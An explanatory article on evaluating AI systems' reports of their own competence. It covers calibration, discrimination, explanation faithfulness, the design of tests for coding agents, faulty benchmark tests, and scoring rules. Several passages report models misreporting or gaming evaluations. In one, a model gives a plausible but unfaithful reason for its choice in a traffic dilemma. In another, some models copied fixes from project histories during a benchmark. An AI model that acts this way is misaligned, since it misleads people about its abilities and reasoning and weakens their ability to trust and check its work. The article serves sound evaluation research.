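# Measuring how well AI systems assess and explain their own competence

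## What a system's report on its own competence claims

An AI system can report on its own competence by stating how likely it is to complete a task, and it can add a reason. Language models, the software agents built on them, and some robots produce such self-reports, which people use to decide whether to hand over a task and how closely to check the result. Competence, which roboticists usually call proficiency, covers how likely a system is to reach a task's goal, and how well, under given conditions and against a given standard. Much of the subject concerns what to compare self-reports with when evaluating them.

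A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it submits a change, called a patch. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected success estimates from such agents on 100 software tasks. One task was to expose a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. An agent that could read the code, but not run or change it, put the chance of success at 45% and added, "Biggest risk is knowing exact Chromium key/enum for classifier without external reference." The patch had to contain the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the browser software underneath qutebrowser, and the agent had nowhere to look it up. A reviewing agent later read the finished patch, found the logic sound and put its chance of success at 82%, but the patch failed.

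The word "self" is a little loose here, because the agents that made the estimates and the agent that wrote the patch were separate runs of the same model. The estimates therefore concern what that model can do, and the estimating agents had no access to what happened inside the coding run.

It is tempting to score the episode on the spot and call 45% wise and 82% foolish. But a task with an 82% chance of success still fails almost one time in five, so a single failure refutes neither number. The 45% report with its reason contains at least four claims:

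1. The number matches results. Of all the tasks that the agent rates at about 45%, about 45% succeed.
2. The number separates tasks. The agent gives higher numbers to tasks it will complete than to tasks it will fail.
3. The reason is the real one. Doubt about the Chromium name is what pulled the estimate down.
4. A listener will draw the right conclusion. An engineer who reads the report ends up with correct expectations of the agent.

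These four need different tests, and a report can pass any one while failing another. All four also depend on agreement about what "success" means, which is less certain than it seems.

### Proficiency, and when a system assesses it

The most careful definition comes from robotics. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) defines a robot's proficiency at a task by four factors: the probability and extent to which it will accomplish the task, within a time bound or throughout a period, across a set of variations in the environment, and relative to the standards of the context. Its running example is a mobile robot with an arm that collects bolts and screws in a bin and takes the bin to a person who builds gearboxes. "80% likely to succeed" could mean that this robot will eventually fill one bin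 on a tidy bench, or that it will fill enough bins every hour to keep production on target, wherever the screws lie. Both are sensible things to report, but the robot might have an 80% chance of doing the first and a 10% chance of doing the second.

The coding agent's 45% estimate doesn't specify most of this. The benchmark supplies the missing details: tests decide whether the patch passes, a run lasts up to roughly 15 minutes, and the repository and tools are fixed. An engineer who asks for an estimate on her own codebase has to specify these details herself. If she also wants code that her colleagues can maintain, an estimate of the chance that the tests pass doesn't cover that requirement.

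Norton and colleagues distinguish three forms of self-assessment, in increasing order of sophistication. The first is an estimate of the probability or extent of success, perhaps with a margin of uncertainty. The second is a set of measurements that correlate with the robot's proficiency, predict it or set bounds on it, such as a count of failed attempts to pick up a screw. The third is an explanation of the causal factors behind the assessment. The qutebrowser report gives an estimate and a fragment of explanation, but no measurements. The scheme also separates uncertainty from predicted performance, since a robot that puts its chance of success at 2% may be very sure that it will fail.

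A system can assess itself before a task (a priori), while it works (in situ) or once it has finished (post hoc). An in-advance estimate helps decide whether to start, an in-progress estimate whether to continue or change the plan, and an after-the-fact estimate whether to accept the result and what to learn from it. An evaluator should not substitute one for another. In research on people, the review *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* warns against treating judgements made before and after a task as interchangeable, because they draw on distinct cognitive resources. For the coding agents, the obvious difference is in the evidence, since the reviewer that gave 82% had a plausible-looking patch to examine and the agent that gave 45% did not.

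Norton and colleagues describe a four-stage flow that begins with self-assessment. The robot assesses its proficiency, it communicates the assessment, the person forms an understanding and conveys it, and the robot perceives the person's intentions, values and assessments. In their example, the robot computes a low confidence of lifting a bin full of screws and announces, "I am unlikely to pick up the bin without dropping it." The person does not see why and asks, so the robot registers the question and communicates again in more detail. If the person had rearranged the bin instead, the robot would have had reason to reassess itself. Some interactions skip a stage (a robot without the right sensors cannot perceive the person's reaction), but the flow helps to locate faults. If someone hands the robot a bin and it drops it, the estimate may have been wrong, the robot may have communicated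 a good estimate badly, or the person may have misheard.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and success rate. If an agent rates 100 tasks at 80% each and completes about 80 of them, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration is a property of a collection of estimates, so a single failed patch does not show whether the agent is well calibrated.

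Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence estimates separate its successes from its failures. An agent that gives a 70% chance of success to every task it later completes and 40% to every task it later fails discriminates perfectly, even if those percentages are inaccurate.

A system can easily have calibration without discrimination, or the reverse. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the standard example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence scores can't help anyone decide which answers to check. An agent would show the opposite pattern if it completed 30 tasks out of 100, having given 95% confidence to those 30 and 85% to the other 70. Its scores would separate the two groups perfectly, but its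 average confidence would be 88% against a success rate of 30%. Real models tend towards a much weaker form of this second pattern. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident about Python tasks, but most could still predict better than chance which tasks they would solve.

Researchers disagree about whether evaluations should prioritize discrimination or calibration. Yona and colleagues favor discrimination, since a user who wants to avoid errors has to know which answers are wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider discrimination less useful in deployment, because confidence scores can rank answers well even when the numbers themselves are meaningless. Much of this disagreement disappears once the decision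 is specified. An engineer with twenty bugs and time to supervise five attempts needs the right ordering, so uniformly inflated numbers do her no harm. If she has one bug and the attempt is expensive, she needs the number itself. Inflated numbers are also easier to fix than poor discrimination, since a record of past results shows how far to lower them. If a system reports 60% for every task, no such correction will show which tasks to avoid.

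### Faithfulness and plausibility

The qutebrowser report also gives a reason. The usual terms for describing explanations come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process that led to the output, and plausible if people find it convincing.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports an explanation that was plausible but unfaithful. The researchers gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, a traffic dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model drove straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures, given that the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model swerved, so its first choice did not come from a general rule against taking action.

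An explanation can also sound implausible and be true. Suppose a coding agent says its estimate is low because the bug report is long. That seems like a poor reason, since long bug reports often describe easy bugs. But if the estimate rises whenever someone shortens the report without changing the task, that is good evidence that the report's length did lower the estimate.

The Chromium reason is plausible, and Kaddour and colleagues credit the agent with identifying the core risk. But that is a judgement about the task, and doesn't show that the missing name affected the 45% estimate, which the model might have produced for any unfamiliar change to a browser. A better check would be to supply the exact name and see whether the estimate rises. Asking programmers whether the reason sounds right would not help. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot assess faithfulness at all, because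 if they understood the model well enough to recognise its real reasons, they would not need the explanation. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out and would fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

A false reason can still give a listener correct expectations. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that "explains" its decisions by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system decides.

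A sound estimate can also fail at this last step. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that people adjust their trust to how confident a model appears. They tend to act on wrong answers that sound sure and double-check correct ones that sound hesitant. One engineer may read "45%" as "roughly a coin toss, worth a try" and another as "it can't do this". At most one of them has understood the report, and we can't tell which from calibration scores.

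### Two yardsticks: the world and the system's internal state

Calibration and discrimination compare a system's report with whether the system succeeds at the task. Faithfulness compares the report with something inside the system. For a stated confidence number, this is the model's intrinsic confidence, meaning how certain it is of an answer, whether or not the answer is true. One way to estimate intrinsic confidence is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

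The two yardsticks can give opposite results for the same sentence. Suppose a model names the wrong television station for the debut of an obscure series, names the same station in 19 of 20 repetitions, and states that it is 95% sure. This is a confident error about the world but an accurate report of the model's internal state, and Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes". They propose that developers aim to match expressed uncertainty to intrinsic uncertainty, because the model in principle has everything it needs to do so, whereas candour cannot supply a missing fact. Their argument concerns short factual questions. The internal yardstick is harder to define for a coding task, because two runs may produce quite different patches that both work.

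A system's report on its own competence can also be accurate without drawing on anything private to the system. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly. Some classifiers read the model's own hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing the question, and others read the hidden states of a different model. Over whole test sets, the model's own states gave little or no advantage. This is partly because questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for another. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own states did about 5% better for factual questions but had no consistent advantage in mathematics. The main comparison used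 three fairly small models, though a larger one showed the same overall pattern. A coding agent's estimate could likewise be accurate because the task looks hard to any competent reader. That is enough for an engineer who only wants to know whether the patch will work, but not for someone who hopes the estimate will reveal what the agent privately "knows".

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives three conditions for a model's report on its internal state to count as introspective. The report must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report, and this influence must not run through text the model has written and can read back. Finally, the model must have registered the state internally before or while describing it. Accuracy is the easiest condition to meet, since a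 model that correctly describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" may only be repeating its training. In about 20% of trials under favourable settings, the best models named a concept that Lindsey had artificially inserted into their internal activity, but he stresses that failure remained the norm.

*Don't Ask* (2026), a study of models' numerical ratings of their own emotion-like states, found that asking for a rating disturbed the state the researchers wanted to measure. Whether asking a model to estimate its competence has a similar effect would need to be tested separately. Checking an outcome, such as whether an agent's patch passes its tests, avoids this risk because the result doesn't depend on what the agent said about the patch.

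### Where the measures come from

Scoring stated probabilities against outcomes began in weather forecasting. Meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to tell a good forecast from a bad one when Brier (1950), at the US Weather Bureau, addressed the problem in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Psychologists drew similar distinctions by asking people how sure they were of their answers in tests of memory and perception. Their term for discrimination is metacognitive sensitivity, or resolution. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, review measures of how closely confidence follows accuracy from one trial to the next, and caution that an ordinary correlation is also affected by a person's general tendency to report high or low confidence.

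The concepts of faithfulness and plausibility come from explainable AI, the study of how to make a system's decisions intelligible. Robotics researchers insisted on specifying time limits, conditions and standards, and on following a report through to the person who receives it. Norton and colleagues point out that self-assessment and explainable AI overlap, but neither contains the other. For example, a robot can state its chances of success without explaining anything, and an explanation can list an algorithm's limits without indicating whether the algorithm will be useful in the current situation.

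Developers of large language models have been slow to take up any of this, even calibration, the oldest part. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each report gave results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figure, although OpenAI had published one for GPT-4.

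## Setting up a test of self-assessment

Before scoring any estimates, an evaluator has to decide which tasks to use, what counts as success, when to ask for an estimate, what the system may look at, how to word the question, and how many times to run each task. Several of these decisions can change the result by as much as the effect the test is meant to detect.

### The tasks

An evaluator can run more tasks when each one is short. Barkan and colleagues used 1,140 Python exercises that a model completes in one step. Kaddour and colleagues ran 100 tasks chosen to be closer to the work that engineers delegate, with changes averaging 107 lines across about four files. The smaller number of tasks makes their results less precise. GPT-5.2-Codex's in-advance estimates scored 0.62 on a discrimination scale where 0.5 is chance, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.75.

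A test also needs enough failures. If an agent completes 98 tasks out of 100, the evaluator has only two failures against which to check the agent's estimates. One remedy is to select tasks by whether the model solved them. In an experiment where models accepted or declined paid contracts, Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve. Accepting everything and declining everything then both earned nothing on average, so a model could expect a profit only if it was better than chance at picking tasks it could solve.

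Balancing successes and failures also distorts a test of calibration. Suppose a well-calibrated agent gives itself an 80% chance of success on each of 100 tasks and completes 80 of them. If an evaluator keeps all 20 failures but only 20 of the successes, the agent's success rate on the remaining tasks is 50%, so it looks 30 points overconfident.

When a test mixes easy and hard sources, a model can do fairly well just by recognising which source a question came from. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to choose between solving a problem themselves and delegating it to a stronger system, then tested them on mathematics problems ranging from school word problems to the AIME, an American competition for strong pupils. To check whether the models were relying only on the source, the researchers shuffled each model's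 decisions among questions from the same source. The real decisions beat the shuffled ones by 3.4 to 9.6 points out of 100, so the models were picking up something about individual questions.

Public tasks may also have been in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified has 500 coding tasks based on resolved bug reports from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. An agent's record on bugs whose fixes it has memorized is a poor guide to how it will do on an engineer's private code. Private tasks avoid this problem, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes.

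### The rule for success

For questions with short answers, the evaluator can require an exact match with the reference answer or accept anything close. Exact matching is easy to reproduce but rejects "the city of Paris" when the reference is "Paris". A lenient rule may accept "Paris or London". *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) graded the same answers both ways, with a lenient rule that accepted an answer if it contained the reference or the reference contained it. Accuracy was about 11 points lower on average under exact matching. That difference alone adds about 11 points of measured overconfidence, even though the models' output is the same.

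Coding benchmarks usually define success by a set of tests that the model doesn't see. Those tests can be wrong, and in 2026 OpenAI published audits of two widely used benchmarks. The first covered 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which Barkan and colleagues had used for their multi-step experiment. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks reviewed. In one task, the model had to change a diagram tool so that it would read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, but the bug report given to the model didn't mention that name, so a correct fix that named the function differently would fail.

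The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks audited, which the auditors chose from those that o3, an OpenAI model, had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the whole benchmark, and the 362 unaudited tasks may include more.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, the source of Kaddour and colleagues' 100 tasks, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final judgement, classed 200 of them as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, software engineers classed 249 tasks as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another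 full audit, which found that 15 to 24% of tasks were unsolvable.

Suppose an agent truly solves 50% of tasks and its stated confidence also averages 50%. If the answer key rejects every correct solution on 30% of the tasks, and the agent is equally good at those and the rest, it scores 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%. An evaluator who trusts the key will report 15 points of overconfidence, even though the agent's average confidence matches its true success rate. The agent's discrimination will look worse too, because out of 100 tasks, 15 of its 65 recorded failures are tasks that it solved and was right to rate highly.

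A task that an audit counts as broken may still accept some correct solutions. A model may happen to pick the function name that the tests require, or may remember it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them it recalled a parameter that the tests required but that the task didn't mention. On SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate had reached 80.3% by the time of the audit, which would have been impossible if 30% of the tasks rejected every solution.

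Tests that check too little raise the agent's score by letting incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. If 20% of tasks rejected every solution and another 10% accepted every solution, the agent in the example would score 45%, and its spurious overconfidence would fall to 5 points.

The same arithmetic roughly indicates how far to trust published results. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, reviewing agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex gave finished patches an average 73% chance of success, but 35% passed. If 30% of those tasks had tests that rejected every correct patch, the true success rate would have been 50%, and the overconfidence would shrink from 38 percentage points to 23. Faulty tests could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

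When auditing tasks to remove bad ones, it is safer to check all of them or a random sample than only those that models failed. Auditing only the failures selects tasks by outcome. It removes unfair failures but keeps undeserved passes, which makes every agent look more competent and less overconfident than it is.

### What to ask about, and when

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, distinguished two quantities that are easy to confuse. P(True) is the probability that a particular answer, which the model has in front of it, is right. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model knows the answer to a question, estimated before it has proposed one. Kaddour and colleagues generalised P(IK) to agents and called the result P(IS), for "I succeed":

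P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | I)

Here, I stands for the information available to whoever makes the estimate. This might be only the task description, or the description plus a half-finished run or a complete patch. P(IS) can therefore differ from one moment to another without inconsistency.

Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, answers "Canberra" seven times in ten and "Sydney" the other three. P(True) should be close to 1 for "Canberra" and close to 0 for "Sydney". P(IK), if it means the chance that the model's next answer will be right, should be 0.7. P(True) therefore needs to be scored against the specific answer the model judged, and P(IK) against fresh answers. If the model answers "Sydney" and gives that answer a 5% chance of being right, an evaluator who scores the 5% against a fresh run that produces "Canberra" will wrongly conclude that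 the model was underconfident.

An evaluator asks for P(True) after the attempt and P(IK) before it, and can ask for P(IS) at any stage. Asking beforehand is most useful when attempts are slow or expensive. To get estimates during the attempt, Barkan and colleagues asked after every tool call (a command or file operation that an agent requests), while Kaddour and colleagues asked 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the run.

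In-advance estimates are harder to collect from reasoning models, which write out long hidden reasoning before they reply. If such a model is asked how likely it is to solve a short Python exercise, it can write and check the whole function in its hidden reasoning before it reports a number. That number is then an after-the-fact estimate, even though the model gives it before the official attempt.

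On short tasks, Barkan and colleagues set the allowance for hidden reasoning to zero and asked for the estimate and the solution in separate prompts, so that the model could not solve the task before estimating whether it would succeed. However, this tests the model in a mode that people may not use for difficult work. The researchers allowed reasoning on the multi-step tasks, where a solution takes many tool calls.

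Forbidding all written reasoning may be unnecessary for a model without a hidden reasoning channel. Yang and colleagues compared two formats, one in which the model wrote an analysis before deciding whether to delegate and one in which it gave its decision first. The two formats led to decisions of similar quality in each of the three settings they tried.

### What the system may see

Before estimating its chance of success, a coding agent could reasonably look at the code and the project's version history. Kaddour and colleagues allowed this but, as in the qutebrowser example, did not let the agent run anything, because they worried that an agent that could try things out would anchor on its own partial solution. The restriction also limits the compute needed for the estimate and keeps it clearly separate from the attempt. An engineer whose own agent will be free to run tests before giving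 an estimate may prefer to allow that in her evaluation, so that she measures the kind of estimate she will actually receive.

Giving an agent the version history requires care because the history sometimes includes the fix. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. An estimating agent with the same access could also find the fix, and its high confidence would then be justified for a reason unrelated to programming ability.

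After-the-fact estimates also depend on whether the answer is presented as the model's own or the user's. Chat models receive a conversation in which markers separate the user's turns from their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and placed the same answer either in the model's turn or in the user's. They did this for all four options of each question, so the answers in the model's turn were often ones it would never have chosen. They then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

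All six open models expressed more confidence in an answer when it was presented as their own. The average increase was 16 points when the researchers measured P(True), 18 when they asked for a percentage and 27 when the model chose from a list of phrases. The increase varied widely between models, from under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B giving percentages to 46 for Qwen3 30B choosing phrases. Calibration was also worse when answers were presented as the model's own. The researchers therefore suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is, which requires no retraining.

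Being told that it wrote an answer may not be the only reason a model rates that answer more highly. Kim and Kang had models rate wrong answers without indicating who had written them, and the models gave their own earlier wrong answers about 4 points more than another model's, possibly because a model finds its own mistakes convincing.

Results for coding agents are less consistent. When Kaddour and colleagues had models review patches from their own family and from another, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Evaluators testing a system's self-assessment should therefore state whose work the system reviewed and how the prompt presented that work.

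### The wording and scale of the question

A reviewer can be asked to confirm that a patch is correct or to look for bugs in it. Kaddour and colleagues tried both, and asking for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. Neither wording is neutral. If a company's engineers will ask "is this right?", testing with the confirming wording measures the overconfidence they will encounter. Testing with the bug-hunting wording as well shows how much they could reduce it by changing the question.

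The usual scale is a percentage, which an evaluator can compare directly with a success rate. Verbal phrases are closer to ordinary conversation, but an evaluator has to convert them to numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced seven phrases evenly from "very low" at 0 to "very high" at 1. On that mapping, a model that gives "very high" as its confidence and is right 90% of the time counts as 10 points overconfident, though the gap may come more from the mapping than from the model. Having the model choose between attempting a task and delegating it, as in Yang and colleagues' study, gives the decision a user needs but no probability to calibrate. Untrained models also often chose to attempt nearly everything.

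Evaluators with access to a model's token probabilities (the probability it assigns to each word or piece of a word as it writes) can use the probability of its answer to measure confidence, instead of asking the model how confident it is. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, let a model reason about a multiple-choice question, appended the phrase "So, the answer is", and recorded the probability the model gave each option. They chose this method because results from asking models vary between studies and were poor in their own preliminary trials.

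Their main experiment also shows why changes to a prompt are hard to interpret. They told models to avoid phrases that accompanied high confidence, and measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and success rate. For a Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, ECE improved from 0.245 to 0.079, but accuracy fell from 62% to 25%. The instruction changed the model's answers as well as its confidence in them, so the two ECE figures describe quite different performances.

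Kim and Kang avoided this by holding the answers fixed. They put questions from four datasets to five open models, giving 20 combinations with 734 to 1,155 questions each. Each reply contained the model's best guess and its stated probability that the guess was right. With the answer, its stated confidence and its correctness settled, they computed the token probability of that same answer after different preceding texts. One text was the bare question followed by "Answer:". Another was the original prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability, followed by the start of the model's reply, "Guess:".

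The study tested whether stated confidence or token probability was the better measure, and how much the result depended on the preceding text. When the prompt contained only the question, the two measures differed by an average of 0.304 in expected calibration error (ECE). Switching to the original prompt changed that gap by 0.287, almost as much as the gap itself. On AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, the gap was 0.145 and the switch changed it by 0.189. On each metric, the better measure changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only statistically clear changes.

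On average, the prompt determined which measure scored higher. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, while token probability scored 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. The average token probability also rose from 0.149 to 0.732, which turned apparent underconfidence into overconfidence. Most of the shift in the gap came from changing the instruction, and very little came from moving the word "Answer:". A plausible reason is that a chat model is likely to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so it assigns a low probability to starting with just "Paris" even when it is highly confident of the fact.

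The effect also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. The experiments covered only short English answers without prior reasoning, so they don't show how large the effect would be for agents. Kim and Kang recommend that anyone who compares the two kinds of confidence report:

- the prompt and decoding settings that produced the answer
- that the token probability and the correctness label both refer to the model's own answer
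- the full text that precedes the answer when its probability is read, including turn markers, and where the answer starts
- how the probabilities of several tokens are combined into one score
- the rule for correctness and the answer format
- a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE
- the method used to compute ECE, with its bins
- paired confidence intervals for the gap, with a winner named only where the intervals exclude zero
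- for answers that the evaluator supplies, their source and exact wording.

The last item is included because wording alone affected stated confidence. Replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the dataset's standard form raised stated confidence by 11 points, about twice the average difference between a correct answer and another model's plausible wrong one. For practical use, Kim and Kang advise measuring confidence with the same prompt that will be used when people rely on it.

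### How many attempts to run

Language models usually answer with some randomness, so a model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. Yang and colleagues therefore ran each problem five times and used the results to label it "can solve" or "should delegate". A mathematics problem was labeled "can solve" if at least one of the five answers was correct. Multiple-choice science questions required at least three correct answers, because a model can guess the right option.

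These rules define different competences. If p is the chance of success on a single attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. For a few values of p, the two rules give:

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one correct in five | At least three correct in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 1% |
| 30% | 83% | 16% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% |
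| 80% | over 99% | 94% |

The science questions had about ten options each, so the top row corresponds to random guessing. Under the lenient rule, a model that guessed every answer would get a "can solve" label on about four questions in ten.

The middle rows matter more for self-assessment. Suppose a model estimates that it has a 30% chance of solving a problem, and this is exactly right for a single attempt. It looks badly underconfident when scored against the lenient label, because such problems are labeled "can solve" 83% of the time, and overconfident when scored against the strict label. The question therefore has to match the label. "Will you get this right?" and "Will you get this right at least once in five tries?" call for different probabilities, and the second question is relevant only if somebody can check the five results and pick out the correct one.

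A single attempt at each task is enough to measure calibration over a large set of tasks, because good and bad luck roughly cancel out. If an evaluator has 500 runs available, 500 different tasks will usually give a better picture of calibration than 100 tasks run five times. Repeated attempts are useful when the evaluator needs the success rate on individual tasks. Yang and colleagues, for example, ran 32 attempts per coding problem to test whether a model's decisions followed its own success rate more closely than another model's.

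Labels from repeated attempts are still noisy. Yang and colleagues checked whether training models to assess themselves had changed which problems the models could solve. They found that 4.5% of the labels differed after training, less than the 5.4% they had expected from random sampling alone.

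## Scoring stated probabilities against outcomes

For each task, an evaluator records the agent's stated confidence pᵢ, between 0 and 1, and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Several scores summarise these pairs, and they can rank two agents' estimates differently. In a small invented data set that illustrates this, an agent attempts ten tasks. It states a confidence of 0.9 on five tasks and completes three of them, and it states 0.6 on the other five and completes one.

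| Stated confidence | Tasks | Successes | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

### Overconfidence, the reliability diagram and ECE

The simplest score is overconfidence, the mean stated confidence minus the success rate:

overconfidence = (1/n) Σ pᵢ − (1/n) Σ yᵢ

Here n is the number of tasks, and Σ means the sum over all of them. The agent's mean confidence is 0.75 and it completed four tasks out of ten, so its overconfidence is 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35. A negative result would mean underconfidence.

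Overconfidence, the mean stated probability minus the success rate, can be near zero even when the stated probabilities are far off, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose an agent states 0.9 on five tasks and 0.3 on five others, and completes three in each group. Its mean stated probability and its success rate are both 0.6, so its overconfidence is zero, but each probability it stated was 0.3 away from the success rate for that group.

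A reliability diagram shows the errors at each level of confidence. The evaluator sorts the tasks into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and plots each bin's success rate against its mean confidence. If the agent is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence. The ten-task agent has one point at (0.9, 0.6) and another at (0.6, 0.2), both well below the line. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the diagram doesn't show how many tasks each point represents. An evaluator should print the counts next to the points, so that readers don't take a bin with three tasks as seriously as one with three hundred.

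ECE reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of tasks in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) × |sₖ − cₖ|

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the gaps |sₖ − cₖ|, weighted by nₖ, where bin k has nₖ tasks, success rate sₖ and mean confidence cₖ. For the ten tasks, ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.35. This equals the overconfidence because the agent was overconfident in both bins. For the agent whose errors cancelled, ECE is 0.3.

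Two variants give large gaps more weight. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.4, and suits cases where one badly wrong confidence level could do serious harm. The root-mean-square version squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, which gives √0.125, or about 0.354. Papers use the name "calibration error" for all of these, so readers have to check the formula before comparing two figures.

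### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. On the five tasks rated 0.9, the agent's three successes contribute 0.1² = 0.01 each and its two failures contribute 0.9² = 0.81 each, for a total of 1.65. On the five tasks rated 0.6, its one success contributes 0.4² = 0.16 and its four failures contribute 0.6² = 0.36 each, for a total of 1.60. Averaged over all ten tasks, the Brier score is (1.65 + 1.60) / 10 = 0.325. This is worse than the 0.25 an agent would score by answering 0.5 on every task, whatever the outcomes.

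The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that an agent can't improve its expected score by stating something other than what it believes. Suppose it believes that its chance of success is q and states p. Its expected score, by its own lights, is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when p = q.

A small change can make a scoring rule improper. Suppose the evaluator used the absolute difference between confidence and outcome instead of its square, with lower scores still being better. An agent that believed it had a 70% chance would then expect a score of 0.42 for saying 0.7 and only 0.30 for saying 1, so developers who trained it on that score would teach it to exaggerate. Under the Brier score, the same agent expects 0.21 for saying 0.7 and 0.30 for saying 1.

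The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the average of −ln(probability given to what actually happened):

log score = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Machine learning researchers know the logarithmic score as negative log likelihood or cross-entropy, and they routinely train models to minimise it. The ten-task agent scores 0.910, while an agent that always says 0.5 scores 0.693. In practice, the logarithmic score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats near-certainty. When a task fails, raising the stated confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 increases that task's Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98, but doubles its logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 4.6. A stated confidence of 1 on a task that fails makes the average logarithmic score infinite. Agents sometimes say "100%", so an evaluator who wants a finite result has to cap the stated probabilities, at 0.99 for example, and the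 choice of cap affects the score. The logarithmic score makes sense where false certainty would be disastrous, but the Brier score is easier to use for most tests of self-assessment.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can push its ECE towards zero by stating its overall accuracy as the probability for every question, regardless of its actual confidence in each answer.

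### Splitting the Brier score

Meteorologists split the Brier score into three parts, which separate calibration from discrimination. With s as the overall success rate:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (nₖ/n)(cₖ − sₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/n)(sₖ − s)²
- uncertainty = s(1 − s)

The equation is exact when every task in a bin has the same stated confidence. Reliability is the squared version of the calibration error, so despite its name, lower is better. Resolution measures how far the success rates in the bins spread out from the overall rate. It is a form of discrimination, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the agent succeeds.

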